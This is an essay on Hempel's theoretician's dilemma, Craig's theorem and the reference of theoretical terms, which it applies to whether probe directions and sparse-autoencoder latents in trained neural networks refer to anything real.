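# The theoretician's dilemma and whether the latent variables of a trained model refer to anything real

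## Theoretical terms, latent variables and features in trained models

The theoretician's dilemma is an argument in the philosophy of science that theoretical terms are unnecessary, whether or not they serve their purpose. Theoretical terms are words such as "electron", "gene" and "drive", which scientists use for things that nobody observes directly. Carl Hempel set out the argument in 1958 and then rejected it. Reference is the relation between a term and the thing it stands for, and a term fails to refer if that thing does not exist. For example, eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for a substance that they thought burning bodies give off, but there is no such substance.

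People who study trained neural networks use theoretical terms such as "latent variable" and "feature" to explain what a network does. They disagree about whether these terms refer to anything or are only a convenient summary of the numbers. Hempel's argument bears on this disagreement because a term might refer to something even if scientists could do without it.

### What a theory is, on Hempel's account

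Science tries to connect observations so that we can infer some from others. Hempel (1958) calls this systematization in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*. It is deductive when the conclusion follows logically from laws and data, as a planet's later position follows from Newton's laws and its present position and momentum. It is inductive when the premises only make the conclusion likely. For example, if Johnny is exposed to measles for the first time when his sister has it, and most children catch it on first exposure, then Johnny will probably catch it too.

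Some scientific laws describe only what anyone can observe, such as wood floating on water or iron rusting in damp air. Others refer to fields and molecules, or to the ego and the libido, and explain the regularities that the simpler laws describe. Hempel thought it remarkable that the greatest advances in connecting observations had come through the second kind, which connects them by way of things nobody observes.

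A theory of that sort has two parts. The first is a set of postulates, the basic sentences from which its other sentences follow by logic. A logician could derive theorems from them without knowing what "mass" or "force" means. The second is a set of interpretative sentences, which link some of the theoretical terms to observational ones. The postulates become a theory about the world only when these sentences are added. The most important kind are rules of measurement.

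Hempel's example is a pair of bodies, such as the two components of a double star, that move under their mutual attraction. An astronomer uses rules of measurement to get a mass, a position and a velocity for each body from instrument readings. The law of gravitation then gives the force between the bodies, and the laws of motion give their positions and velocities at a later time. The astronomer applies the rules of measurement in reverse to predict the later readings. The calculation starts and ends with observations and uses theoretical quantities in between. Psychological theories often have the same structure, connecting a stimulus to a response through drives or inhibitions.

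An interpretative sentence need not define the term it interprets. An electric field, for instance, has observable effects only where there is a suitable detector. The interpretative sentence therefore has the form "if a detector is present, then if there is a field, the detector responds", which doesn't determine whether there is a field where there is no detector. Hempel allowed interpretative sentences of any logical form, provided that the whole set is finite, is consistent with the postulates and makes real use of both vocabularies. Philosophers call the result a partial interpretation. *What's Wrong with the Received View on the Structure of Scientific Theories?* reports that Putnam, Achinstein and others held that nobody could formulate this idea precisely enough for its purpose.

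### The line between observational and theoretical terms

Hempel calls a term observational if, in suitable circumstances, people can tell by direct observation whether it applies. He expected different observers to agree when they use such terms, for example to describe the reading on a dial, a change of colour in a test tube or what a rat does in a maze. Theoretical terms are usually meant to refer to things that nobody can observe directly.

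The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) distinguishes two senses in which a term can be theoretical. The term may refer to something unobservable, or its meaning may depend on the axioms of a theory, as the meaning of "force" depends on Newton's laws. The two senses often cover the same terms in physics, but very different ones for neural networks.

Most of the criticism fell on the first idea. In *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962), Maxwell imagined a scientist called Jones, working before the microscope was invented. Jones guesses that creatures too small to see, which he calls "crobes", carry disease from person to person. He has people disinfect what the sick have touched, and within ten years the death rate falls by 40 per cent. Philosophers object that crobes are unobservable in principle, so the word must be a convenient fiction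 or part of a calculating device. A school of psychologists grants that crobes may exist but holds that medicine should ignore them because they are superfluous links in the causal chain. Later, the compound microscope is invented and people use it to look at crobes.

Maxwell argued that no natural break separates seeing from inferring. One can look through a vacuum, a windowpane, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope or a strong one. If only unaided sight counts as observation, someone behind a closed window merely infers the rain that someone at an open window observes. Molecules form a similar series, running without a gap from hydrogen to a diamond large enough to hold. It would be absurd to say that things exist a little less at each step. Maxwell also described how people might come to perceive electrons, given new particles that barely disturb electrons and a drug that opens a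 new sense. He thought this wildly improbable but not contradictory, and concluded that any nonlogical term is a possible candidate for an observation term.

This is a good argument against using the line to decide what exists, but a weaker one against drawing a line at all, because the two ends of a series with no sharp break can still be very different. Carnap (1966), whose picture of theories Hempel largely shared, conceded that there is a continuum. He noted that a physicist will say the strength of an electric current is observed, while a philosopher will object that only the ammeter's pointer is observed, and that neither is misusing the word.

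Hilary Putnam objected, also in 1962, that observational terms can apply to unobservable things and theoretical terms to observable ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* illustrates this with "red corpuscle", which applies a colour word to something too small to see, and "the moon is a satellite", which applies a word from astronomical theory to something in plain view. A follower of Carnap can answer by splitting "red" into "red₁" for visible things and "red₂" for invisible ones. This is consistent but looks contrived, since Newton presumably meant the same thing by colour when he wrote about beams of light and about the corpuscles in them.

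Hempel's argument survives these objections because it doesn't require a line between the visible and the invisible. He admitted that his own criterion was vague and added that nothing in the essay depended on exactly where the boundary fell. In his formal statement, he replaced observational terms with a basic vocabulary of terms that people already understand before the theory is introduced. "Malleable" and "hungry" could belong to it, though neither is strictly observational, because observers agree well enough on when to use them. The boundary then depends on the theory in question. David Lewis later drew it in the same way, with theoretical terms as those that a given theory introduces and the rest as those available beforehand. The argument from historians of science that all observation depends on some theory is less of a threat to this version, which requires only that people can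 describe the data without relying on the particular theory at issue.

Hempel himself came to doubt the wider picture. In four lectures between 1965 and 1971, he moved from calling it "misleading" to holding that one of its main problems, how theoretical terms get their meanings, rested on a mistake. He proposed instead to divide a theory into internal principles, which describe the entities and processes it posits, and bridge principles, which connect these to phenomena that scientists could already describe. He objected to the older picture partly because the data a theory explains are often not strictly observational. For example, Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom accounts for the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits, and "wavelength" comes from earlier physics. He also argued that the postulates cannot be true merely because they fix the meanings of their terms, since then no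 experiment could count against them. And he no longer saw why there must be sentences that specify what a theoretical term means, when scientists may learn to use the term without them.

In *On Hempel on Hempel*, Lutz (2024) argues that most of this criticism attacks a position Hempel never held. He is plainly right about observation, since the 1958 essay contains the passage about a vocabulary that people already understand. He also points out that the essay's logical results apply to a theory's postulates and linking sentences taken together, so they don't depend on how the theory is divided. The complaint about meaning is harder to dismiss. Lutz replies that Carnap had by then found a general way to separate what a theory asserts from what it merely stipulates, and that Hempel ignored it. That reply addresses how to sort a theory's sentences, but it leaves open how a term comes to refer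 to one thing in the world and not another.

### Latents, activations and features

Statisticians have long worked with unobserved quantities of their own. A latent-variable model describes observed data *x* together with something unobserved, *z*. To build one, as Farouni (2017), in *A Contemporary Overview of Probabilistic Latent Variable Models*, explains, the statistician starts from the joint distribution of everything, observed and unobserved, and breaks it into simpler factors:

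p(x, z) = p(z) p(x | z)

Suppose *x* is a student's exam answers and *z* is the student's ability. The factor p(z) describes how ability varies among students, and p(x | z) gives the probability of each set of answers at a given ability. Since nobody records *z*, the model can be compared with data only through p(x), the sum or integral of p(x, z) over all values of *z*. This is close to Hempel's picture, with *z* as the theoretical term, *x* as the observations, and p(x | z) as the link between them. The statistician chose the name "ability", and the mathematics doesn't require *z* to cause *x* or to be anything more than a device that gives p(x) the right shape.

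In a neural network the intermediate quantities are activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines them layer by layer. The input is a₀, each later layer computes a vector of numbers from the one before, aₗ = gₗ(aₗ₋₁), and the last vector is the output. Training fixes the functions gₗ but does not label the numbers, and a human reader can't tell what a vector of several thousand of them means.

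A linear probe is one way to interpret such a vector *a*. The researcher collects inputs with and without a known property, for example requests that a chatbot refuses and requests that it answers, and fits weights *w* and a constant *c* so that the score *w·a + c* separates the two groups. If the score also separates new inputs, the property is decodable from that layer. Joshi and colleagues warn that this does not show that the model represents refusal at that layer, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

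A probe's weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations. Many researchers likewise think of a feature as a property that the network represents, with activations moving along a particular direction when the property is present. Early work on image networks looked for features in single neurons, such as one for red and another for vertical edges, but this did not work well in larger models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis that many in the field adopted instead, that a network spreads each feature across many neurons and fits in more features than it has neurons by using directions almost at right angles to one another. The strong feature hypothesis is a bolder conjecture that such features make up more or less everything a network computes.

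Probes find only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first. Let *x* now stand for one activation vector. The SAE computes a code *f* from it, and from the code a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + d

Here *W* and *D* are matrices, *b* and *d* are vectors of constants, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Each entry of *f* is one latent of the SAE, and there are usually many more latents than entries in *x*. Training adjusts the matrices and constants so that x̂ comes close to *x* while only a few latents are above zero for any one input. A common way to do both is to minimise

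‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where a larger λ makes for fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Each column of *D* is a direction, so the second equation rebuilds the activation vector as a constant plus a short sum of directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent. The researcher then reads through the texts on which a given latent is active and gives it a name.

Naming the latents is the weak step. Joshi and colleagues point out that training finds one sparse way to reconstruct the activations but does not show that it is the only one. A description that predicts when a latent will be active does not show what the latent does inside the network, and such descriptions can score well even when the underlying structure is random. Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state which conclusions hold across all the explanations that fit the evidence. They acknowledge that this is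 a claim about what one can recover from a network, and it leaves open which entities exist.

### Two questions about reference

Suppose a network learns to predict moves in the board game Othello from written records of games and never receives a picture of the board. A researcher finds a latent whose value is high whenever a black disc is on a particular square. Does the latent stand for the state of that square, or only for some pattern in the lists of moves that usually accompanies that state? This is a question about reference to the world, since the latent is inside the model and the square is outside it.

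Suppose that another researcher trains an SAE on a language model, finds a latent that is active almost exclusively on Arabic text, and begins to write about "the Arabic feature". That phrase might stand for a single unit that the language model uses, or the model might have a dozen separate variables, for news, scripture, poetry and so on, which the SAE has lumped together. SAEs of different sizes divide the same activations more finely or more coarsely, and Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to choose among the results. The question here is whether a term in the researcher's vocabulary refers to something in the network.

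The word "feature" is used both for a component inside a model and for what that component represents, so the two are easily confused. Williams and colleagues separate them using a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the internal component that carries the information, such as a direction in activation space. Its content is the external condition that the component represents, such as Arabic text or a disc on a square. They say a component represents something only if its function is to encode that information and so guide behaviour, so correlation alone is not enough.

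The answers can differ. The researcher's "Arabic feature" might refer to a unit that the model uses but that responds to any right-to-left script, including Hebrew. The phrase would then refer to something in the network but misdescribe what it represents. Or a probe might find a direction that tracks Arabic perfectly but that no later layer uses. That direction exists, but by Williams and colleagues' definition it represents nothing.

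Anyone with a copy of a network can read every activation exactly, on any input, as often as they like. Physics has no close parallel, since nobody can look at an electron, and for most of the history of the subject, doubts about electrons were doubts about things beyond the reach of the senses. An SAE latent can be read too, because its value is a fixed function of the activations. It resembles specific gravity, one of Hempel's simplest examples, which a physicist can always replace with weight divided by volume. Maxwell's series of better and better instruments does not apply here, since a better instrument would have nothing more to reveal. In the Othello case, the square on the board can be inspected as well, and the dispute is over whether the activations stand for it.

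"Feature" is still a theoretical term, but in the second of the two senses, in which a term's meaning depends on a theory. Under Joseph Sneed's test for that sense, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a term is theoretical if every way of finding out where it applies relies on some axiom of the theory. Force is theoretical in classical mechanics but distance is not, since one can measure a distance without assuming Newton's laws. A researcher who uses an SAE to find features assumes that the network builds each activation vector from a few of a large set of directions. If that assumption is false, training will still produce latents with values the researcher can read off, but there will be no reason to take them for features of the network.

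The theoretical part of "the Arabic feature" is the researcher's claim about the numbers, namely that the network uses this direction as a unit, that it will do so on untested texts, and that a change along the direction will change what the model writes. Hempel noticed that scientists use theoretical terms in this open-ended way, treating their observational criteria as "symptoms or indications" of an entity and expecting to find more such symptoms. A researcher who treats the latent's value as a symptom of the feature goes beyond the SAE's equations, which define the latent completely but don't establish whether the network contains any such unit.

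## Hempel's dilemma, premise by premise

### Skipping the middle link

The dilemma grew out of a dispute among psychologists over whether they needed to mention inner states. Clark Hull explained learned behaviour through quantities such as habit strength. Nobody observes habit strength, but Hull's equations connected it to an animal's past training and to its responses. In a 1943 passage that Hempel quotes, Hull asked why a theorist should use "several equations where one would do" if the equations lead securely from observable conditions to an observable response.

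The behaviourist B. F. Skinner (1953), in *Why Organisms Behave*, argued that psychologists could explain behaviour by its external causes, without referring to inner states. He described a causal chain in which an external event, such as depriving an animal of water, produces an inner condition, such as thirst, which produces behaviour, such as drinking. Psychologists could seldom observe the inner condition. If they inferred the thirst from the drinking, it could not explain the drinking. If they inferred it from the hours without water, they still had to know about those hours. Nor could they alter thirst directly. They had to withhold water or feed the animal salt, so the advice to "make it thirsty" was no help unless it came with such a method, and then mentioning thirst was an unnecessary complication. Likewise, if a man steals a loaf because he is hungry, the conditions that made him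 hungry are enough to explain the theft.

Behind this lies a simple fact about functions. Let *d* be the hours without water, *t* the degree of thirst and *b* the amount the animal drinks. Then:

if t = f(d) and b = g(t), then b = g(f(d))

The last equation is a law relating deprivation to drinking, with no term for thirst. It fails only if the chain has what Skinner called a weak spot, where one link does not determine the next. He granted that independent knowledge of the middle link would be valuable. Thirst is a present condition, so a psychologist who could measure it could predict drinking without knowing the animal's history. But he thought such knowledge was seldom, if ever, available.

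### Floating bodies

Hempel found the same pattern in elementary physics. "Wood floats on water; iron sinks in it" is a law in observational terms, but a poor one. It covers two materials and one liquid, and it has exceptions, since some kinds of wood sink and a hollow iron sphere can float. Physicists do better with specific gravity, which is weight divided by volume:

s(x) = w(x) / v(x)

A solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is less than the liquid's. Suppose a hollow iron sphere weighs 2,000 grams and has a volume of 2,500 cubic centimetres, and 500 cubic centimetres of water weigh 500 grams. The sphere's specific gravity is 0.8 and the water's is 1, so the sphere will float. This calculation uses four measurements to predict something anyone can see, but it relies on two specific gravities that nobody measured directly. Hempel counted specific gravity as a hypothetical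 entity to keep the example simple.

The term is easy to remove, because a physicist can say instead that a solid body floats on a liquid if its weight divided by its volume is less than the liquid's weight divided by its volume. This version makes the same predictions as the one that uses the term, both for the sphere and for every other body. The improvement on the crude law came entirely from comparing the two ratios, which doesn't require a name for them.

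Specific gravity has an explicit definition in terms of weight and volume. Most theoretical terms have no such definition, so a scientist can't remove them by substitution. Hempel relied on Craig's theorem for these terms. By this result in logic, almost any theory can be replaced by one that uses only observational terms and makes the same deductive connections among observations.

### The argument set out

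Hempel gave the name "paradox of theorizing" to the claim that a theory's terms become dispensable once they do their job. The dilemma adds the case in which they don't do it. With the assumptions from his discussion written in, the argument runs as follows:

1. The only purpose of a theory's terms and principles is to connect observation statements deductively.
2. Laws that mention only observables can make every such connection that the theory makes.
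3. So if a theory's terms and principles serve their purpose, they are unnecessary.
4. If they do not serve their purpose, they are unnecessary.
5. Either they serve their purpose or they do not.
6. So the terms and principles of any theory are unnecessary.

A strict behaviourist would welcome this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, behaviourism in its fullest sense includes the claim that behaviour can be explained without ultimate reference to mental events or inner psychological processes. By the same argument, physics could explain what we observe without ultimate reference to electrons.

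The argument is valid, and nobody is likely to dispute lines 4 and 5. Hempel accepted line 2 because of Craig's theorem. He rejected line 1 because he thought a satisfactory theory must also support inductive explanation and prediction, be economical, and be fertile in the sense of leading scientists to new connections. If a theory has these further purposes, a replacement that preserves only its deductive connections may not be good enough, and line 3 no longer follows.

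Hempel reports earlier replies from the psychologists Edward Tolman and Kenneth Spence, who said that the single equation from conditions to response would be too complicated for anyone to think of all at once. People could find it only by breaking it into simpler steps connected by intervening variables. This is a good reason to use such variables, but it would be just as good if they referred to nothing real.

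Hull's own reply was about causation. A rat's response today may depend on training that ended weeks ago, and he found it hard to believe that a stimulus could act as a cause long after it had ceased. He thought something must exist at the time of the response, and he called it habit strength. On this view, even if an equation relates the training directly to the response, the causal process must include something in between. Hempel thought the reasoning sounded "somewhat metaphysical" and preferred to defend continuous theories because they are mathematically simpler and tend to have fewer exceptions. Yet many of Skinner's successors came to accept something like Hull's position. According to *Neo-Skinnerian Psychology*, the typical follower now accepts that explaining the effects of different schedules of reward requires information-processing mechanisms, which bridge the time between the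 environmental cause and the behaviour.

### From unnecessary to unreal

The dilemma's conclusion is that scientists could do without the word "electron" and the laws that contain it. This is a claim about words and sentences, and it doesn't logically imply that there are no electrons.

"The objection to inner states is not that they do not exist", Skinner wrote, but that they are irrelevant to an analysis of behaviour as a function of outside conditions. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 20*, he added that his programme does not treat the organism as "actually empty".

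Skinner did call some inner causes fictional, but for a different reason. When a professor walks into the wrong classroom, people say that his mind is absent, and when his lectures get worse, they say that his mind is failing. Each time, they give the mind exactly the property needed to explain what he did. Skinner objected that people invent such causes on the spot, with no evidence for them apart from the behaviour. That objection would hold even if the term were indispensable, whereas the objection to thirst as a middle link is only that psychologists can skip it.

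It is easy to slide from one objection to the other. Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (1)*, an introduction to the dilemma, begins with the claim that scientists can in principle dispense with theoretical concepts. It then describes them as superfluous for saying anything about the world, and suggests that perhaps the only value of theories is as instruments. Empiricism, it concludes, seemed condemned to become some form of instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction and not descriptions of hidden things. To get there from line 6, the argument needs another premise:

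7. If we can do without a theory's terms, we should not believe in the things they are supposed to stand for.
8. So we should not believe in those things.

Even line 8 concerns what to believe, and someone who wanted to say that electrons do not exist would have to add more.

People who value parsimony may find line 7 attractive. Ockham's razor is the principle of not assuming more things than necessary, and according to line 6 a whole class of assumptions is unnecessary. Skinner appealed to parsimony when he complained that an explanation in terms of thirst is "more complex than it need be", although he used parsimony to decide what to study, not what exists.

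The philosopher W. V. Quine's criterion of ontological commitment supports line 7 only when combined with a preference for theories with fewer commitments, which is parsimony again. As Hempel explains the criterion, a theory is committed to whatever its variables must range over for the theory to be true. For example, anyone who asserts that there is a prime number greater than a million is committed to numbers. A physicist who replaces a theory of electrons with laws about meter readings therefore sheds a commitment to electrons. The criterion identifies that difference but gives no reason to accept one theory over the other.

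As it stands, line 7 is false, because we can do without a term and still need the thing it refers to. One of Hempel's examples of a definition is that a son is a male offspring. A genealogist could replace "son" with "male offspring" in every family tree, and the trees would still include the same sons. Similarly, the law of floating, restated without the term "specific gravity", is still about the same ratio.

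A defender could restrict line 7 to terms that have no definition and that posit something further, such as electrons. But the restricted premise still couldn't separate the terms that refer from those that don't, because Craig's theorem gives nearly every theory, true or false, an observational replacement. A logician could construct one for the phlogiston theory of burning and another for its successor, the oxygen theory, once both were written out in a formal language. Under the premise, we would then have as much reason to disbelieve in oxygen as in phlogiston.

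The replacement also does not contradict the theory it replaces. Hempel notes that the original theory implies the Craig replacement, but the replacement does not imply the theory. A physicist who accepts only the replacement therefore claims less about the world and runs less risk of error, but does not deny that electrons exist. This kind of parsimony leads at most to agnosticism. Scientists went further when they gave up phlogiston, because they adopted a rival account of burning in which phlogiston did not exist.

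Parsimony also need not favour leaving the middle link out. Suppose that water deprivation and salt both make a rat thirsty, and that thirst affects both how much it drinks and how hard it will work for water. If the two treatments act only through a single inner state, and drinking always rises with that state, then any dose of salt that makes the rat drink as much as a day's deprivation does should also make it work as hard. Four separate laws, one for each pairing of treatment and response, could describe this match but would give no reason to expect it. In *Black box inference*, Sober (1998) proposed a way to test a model with intervening variables against one without them. He applied it to an experiment on conditioning and to the question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, an understanding that others have beliefs and desires. Skinner was right that knowing about the middle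 link cannot change how the outer links are related, but a hypothesis about the middle link can change what a scientist predicts about that relation before anyone has measured it.

Part of line 7 still holds. People sometimes argue that we must believe in electrons because physics would be impossible without them. Dispensability would undercut that argument, but it would not affect any other argument for electrons.

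### When a theory's entities exist

Hempel's account of what it takes for theoretical terms to refer does not depend on whether the terms are dispensable. He first set aside a trivial answer, which is to translate the term. An English speaker can explain that Freud's word *Verdrängung* designates repression and *Sublimierung* designates sublimation, but anyone who understands the words can accept this translation and still wonder whether people repress anything.

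Hempel argued that to say the elementary particles of physics exist is to say that the universe contains particles of certain kinds, which obey certain laws and produce certain observable symptoms in certain circumstances. These are the theory's own claims, so to claim that its terms have factual reference amounts to claiming that the theory is true, and scientists can test both claims through the theory's observable consequences. The same goes for the drives and habit strengths in a theory of learning. The account assumes that theoretical sentences can be true or false, which Hempel acknowledged some philosophers would not grant.

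Hempel concluded that even if scientists could define every theoretical term in observational vocabulary, and so do without them, the terms would still refer if the theory is true. Specific gravity clearly meets this condition.

A term can also help to connect observations without referring to anything. Hempel imagined a theory made up of the postulates of an exotic geometry, whose terms have been given no meaning, and one sentence saying that if the postulates hold, then certain well-supported generalisations about learning hold. This theory implies all the generalisations, so it makes every deductive connection that they make. Hempel used the case to show that a good theory must meet further conditions, such as simplicity and the power to suggest new laws. The theory's success in connecting observations also gives no reason to think that its geometrical terms refer to anything in a learning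 rat.

Hempel admitted in a footnote that equating the existence of a theory's entities with the theory's truth is slightly too strong. A theory of electrons is the claim that electrons in particular behave in a certain way. The claim that its entities exist is only that some things or other behave that way. The theory implies this weaker claim, but not the reverse. Logicians write the weaker claim as a Ramsey sentence, in which "there is something that" replaces each theoretical term.

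A more serious objection concerns theories that are partly false. A theory in Hempel's sense is all its postulates and linking sentences taken together, so one false law makes the whole theory false. If saying that a theory's entities exist amounts to saying that the theory is true, then physicists who are wrong about one law of particle physics can no longer say that the particles exist. The account treats the theory's vocabulary as a unit, so they can't keep "electron" while giving up some other term.

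Retreating to the weaker existence claim helps only if the mistake has no observable effects. As Hempel points out, the Ramsey sentence has the same observational consequences as the theory, so a failed prediction refutes both. Hempel also noticed that scientists use theoretical terms in an open-ended way, which is hard to reconcile with this account. They take any assumptions they add to a theory to be about the same entities as before, and they usually do the same when they correct a theory. An adequate account has to allow a term to refer even when some of what scientists say about the thing is false.

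That repair need not reintroduce dispensability. Whether electrons exist depends on what the universe contains, not on which vocabulary a physicist could manage with.

### The dilemma for a trained model

A neural network fits Skinner's chain almost exactly. Let *x* be the input, *a* the activations at some layer and *y* the output:

if a = g(x) and y = h(a), then y = h(g(x))

If the input determines the hidden variables and the hidden variables determine the output, then the input determines the output. For a chatbot that chooses its words partly at random, the output can be defined as the probabilities of the possible next words. Someone who only wanted to predict answers from prompts could in principle replace any description of activations with an enormous table listing the output for each prompt. So terms for hidden variables are unnecessary whether or not they connect inputs to outputs.

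In this case the step from "unnecessary" to "unreal" is a mistake, because the computer calculates the activations on its way to the output. The table also leaves out how the network gets there. For example, two tiny networks might both turn a number *x* into 2*x* + 2, but the first doubles the number and then adds 2, while the second adds 1 and then doubles the result. Their input-output tables are identical. But for an input of 3, the middle value is 6 in the first network and 4 in the second, and if an engineer sets the middle value to 5, the first network will output 7 and the second 10.

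Skinner's practical reasons for skipping the middle link are also much weaker for a neural network. He wrote that psychologists could seldom observe the link and had no way to change it directly at the right moment. Researchers can both observe and directly change a network's activations. He accepted that a technique for operating on the middle link would increase control over behaviour, but thought that psychologists would still have to study the external conditions. For a language model, these would include the prompt and the training data. As with Hull's rats, the training is over by the time the model responds, so it can affect the response only through something present in the network, namely the functions that training has fixed.

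The same argument applies to what a network's variables represent. In the Othello example, the rules and the list of moves so far determine the colour of the disc on every square. A description of the game that mentioned only moves would therefore support the same predictions as one that included the discs, even though the discs exist. A sceptic may be right that the network's latent stands only for a pattern in the moves, but it is no evidence for this that the moves suffice for prediction, because they would also suffice if the latent stood for the disc.

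The researcher's term for a sparse autoencoder's latent can also be replaced, as easily as "specific gravity" can. This doesn't count against the claim that "the Arabic feature" refers to something in the network. On Hempel's account, the phrase refers if what the researcher says about the feature is true, such as that the network uses this direction as a unit and that the unit responds to Arabic and to no other script. If the unit also responds to Hebrew, the account, read strictly, implies that the phrase refers to nothing, which is awkward because the unit is real.

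## How theoretical terms can be eliminated, and at what cost

A physicist can eliminate the term "specific gravity" by replacing it with its definition in terms of weight and volume. If every theoretical term had such a definition, scientists could rewrite any theory in observational language and lose only its brevity. The early logical empiricists, whose movement included Carnap and Hempel, hoped to show that every empirically meaningful sentence could be translated this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap in effect gave up that hope when he accepted theoretical terms. One reason was a problem about untested objects.

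### Definitions and untested objects

The obvious way to define a term such as "expects food" is by a test. The psychologist Edward Tolman and two colleagues did this in 1946 for rats in a maze. A hungry rat has learned to run along a certain path and is now on that path, but something blocks the way. Several other paths lead off, and one of them points straight at a location L. To say that the rat expects food at L is to say that, under these conditions, it will run down the path that points to L. Hempel writes definitions of this kind as

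Qx ≡ (Cx ⊃ Ex)

An object *x* has property Q if and only if the following holds: if *x* is under test conditions C, then *x* shows response E.

Carnap had already found the flaw in such definitions. In standard logic, an "if … then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A rat asleep in its cage is not under the test conditions, so the first part is false and the conditional is true. The definition therefore implies that the sleeping rat, like every other rat that nobody has put in the maze, expects food at L.

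One could ask for a stronger "if", so that a rat expects food when it is in a state that would cause it to run down the path. Hempel thought the idea of causal necessity was not yet clear enough for this to help. Carnap's own solution was to settle for less than a definition, with what he called a reduction sentence:

Cx ⊃ (Qx ≡ Ex)

If a rat is in the test, it expects food at L if and only if it takes the path to L. If the rat is not in the test, this sentence is still true but implies nothing about what the rat expects. Tolman and his colleagues probably meant this, because they added that a rat does not expect food at L if, under the same conditions, it does not take the path.

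A reduction sentence gives only part of a term's meaning, so a psychologist can't use it to eliminate the term. For example, "The sleeping rat expects food" has no equivalent in observational terms. The psychologist can add a second test to cover more cases, but the two reduction sentences together then imply that anything that passes the first test will also pass the second if someone applies it. This is a law about observable behaviour, and it might be false. A set of reduction sentences therefore partly stipulates what a word means and partly describes the world, two functions that philosophers usually keep separate. The interpretative sentences in Hempel's picture of a theory generalise this idea.

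In 1956 Carnap added that even a completed test is seldom conclusive for the terms of a developed science. A compass needle that swings near a wire is a sign of an electric current, but only if nothing else, such as a magnetic storm, is disturbing the needle. A rule for measuring mass by handling a body does not work for bodies too small to see or too large to move.

Hempel replied that this does not rule out definitions, because a definition need not provide a test that anyone could finish. Suppose we define a magnet as a thing that attracts every iron object in its vicinity. All the terms are observational, yet no finite number of trials could prove that something is a magnet, because the definition covers every piece of iron that ever comes near it. Hempel also showed that, with enough set theory, one can define every length, including irrational ones, by reference to copies of a standard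 metre bar. But measuring with rigid rods always gives a rational number. In Euclidean geometry, the diagonal of a square with sides of 100 centimetres has an irrational length. That would be false if the measuring procedure strictly defined length.

Richard Braithwaite, another philosopher of science, thought that definitions would also stop theories from growing. If the readings of a mercury thermometer define temperature, physicists cannot extend the term to temperatures at which mercury boils or freezes without abandoning the definition. Hempel saw nothing illogical in replacing it. He concluded that no general argument settles whether scientists could define all their theoretical terms, but nobody could yet define all the terms in use. Showing that scientists can do without theoretical terms therefore requires a method that works without definitions.

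### Craig's theorem

In 1953, the logician William Craig published a method for eliminating theoretical terms from a theory. It preserves only the theory's observational consequences and doesn't translate the theory sentence by sentence.

Hempel explains why that is enough for deductive purposes. Suppose that a theory *T*, together with an observation O₁, implies a second observation O₂. Then *T* by itself implies the sentence "if O₁, then O₂". This sentence contains no theoretical terms, so it is one of *T*'s observational theorems, and we can use it to deduce O₂ from O₁ without *T*. The same is true of every other deductive connection that *T* establishes between observations, so *T*'s observational theorems together establish exactly the same connections.

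That set is infinite, and to turn it into a theory, a logician has to choose some of its sentences as axioms. A mechanical procedure must be able to tell whether a given sentence is an axiom, because otherwise nobody could check a proof. Logicians call a set decidable if some procedure can always determine, in finitely many steps, whether a given sentence belongs to it. They call a set recursively enumerable, which is a weaker condition, if a machine can list its members one after another, even if the list never ends. The theorems of an ordinary theory are always recursively enumerable but often not decidable.

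Hilary Putnam, in *Craig's theorem* (1979), a reprint of a paper from 1965, states Craig's basic observation: if a machine can list a set of axioms for a theory, then the theory also has a decidable set of axioms. The construction has three steps:

1. List every proof in *T*, starting with the shortest, and write down the sentence that each one proves.
2. Cross out every sentence that contains a theoretical term. Call the remaining sentences S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on.
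3. Replace the *n*th sentence by *n* copies of itself, joined by "and".

The axioms of the Craig replacement are therefore

S₁, S₂ ∧ S₂, S₃ ∧ S₃ ∧ S₃, …

"Iron rusts and iron rusts" is logically equivalent to "iron rusts", so the new axioms have exactly the same consequences as the sentences they replace.

The repetition makes the set decidable. To check whether "iron rusts and iron rusts and iron rusts" is an axiom, the logician notes that it contains three copies of one sentence, generates the list up to the third entry, and checks whether that entry is "iron rusts". The whole sentence also counts as one copy of itself, so the logician compares it with the first entry too. These are the only two ways to read it, so if both checks fail, it is not an axiom.

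The original list allows no such check. A logician looking for "iron rusts" could go through a million entries without finding it, and it might still be the next one. With the new axioms, the logician can count the copies and so knows how far to look. Matos (2014) points out in *What are the recursion theoretic properties of a set of axioms?* that the axioms therefore depend on which machine produces the list. A machine that listed the same theorems in another order would give a different set of axioms. In Newton's mechanics the axioms are the basic laws, but in a Craig replacement a sentence's place among the axioms reflects only when the machine listed it.

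Almost any theory meets the theorem's conditions, which require mechanical ways to recognise the theory's terms, postulates and valid proofs, and to sort the terms into two vocabularies. It doesn't matter where the line between the vocabularies falls. Ketland notes in *Craig's Theorem* that a logician could use the same method to remove mathematical terms from physics or mental terms from psychology. Hempel knew of only one important exception, a theory whose links to observation are too vague to state. The statistician Abraham Wald thought that the links between theory and reality would always be somewhat vague and could never be part of the theory. Hempel answered that scientists might express the vagueness in definite statements of probability, and then the theorem would apply.

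### What the replacement lacks

Craig wrote that his axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". People normally choose a few axioms from which the rest of a theory follows, but Craig's method turns every observational theorem into an axiom, in at least one of its many equivalent forms. The resulting set of axioms is always infinite, even when a short list of observational laws would have been enough. Craig also proved that for some theories no finite list in observational terms would be enough, and that no general method can identify which theories these are.

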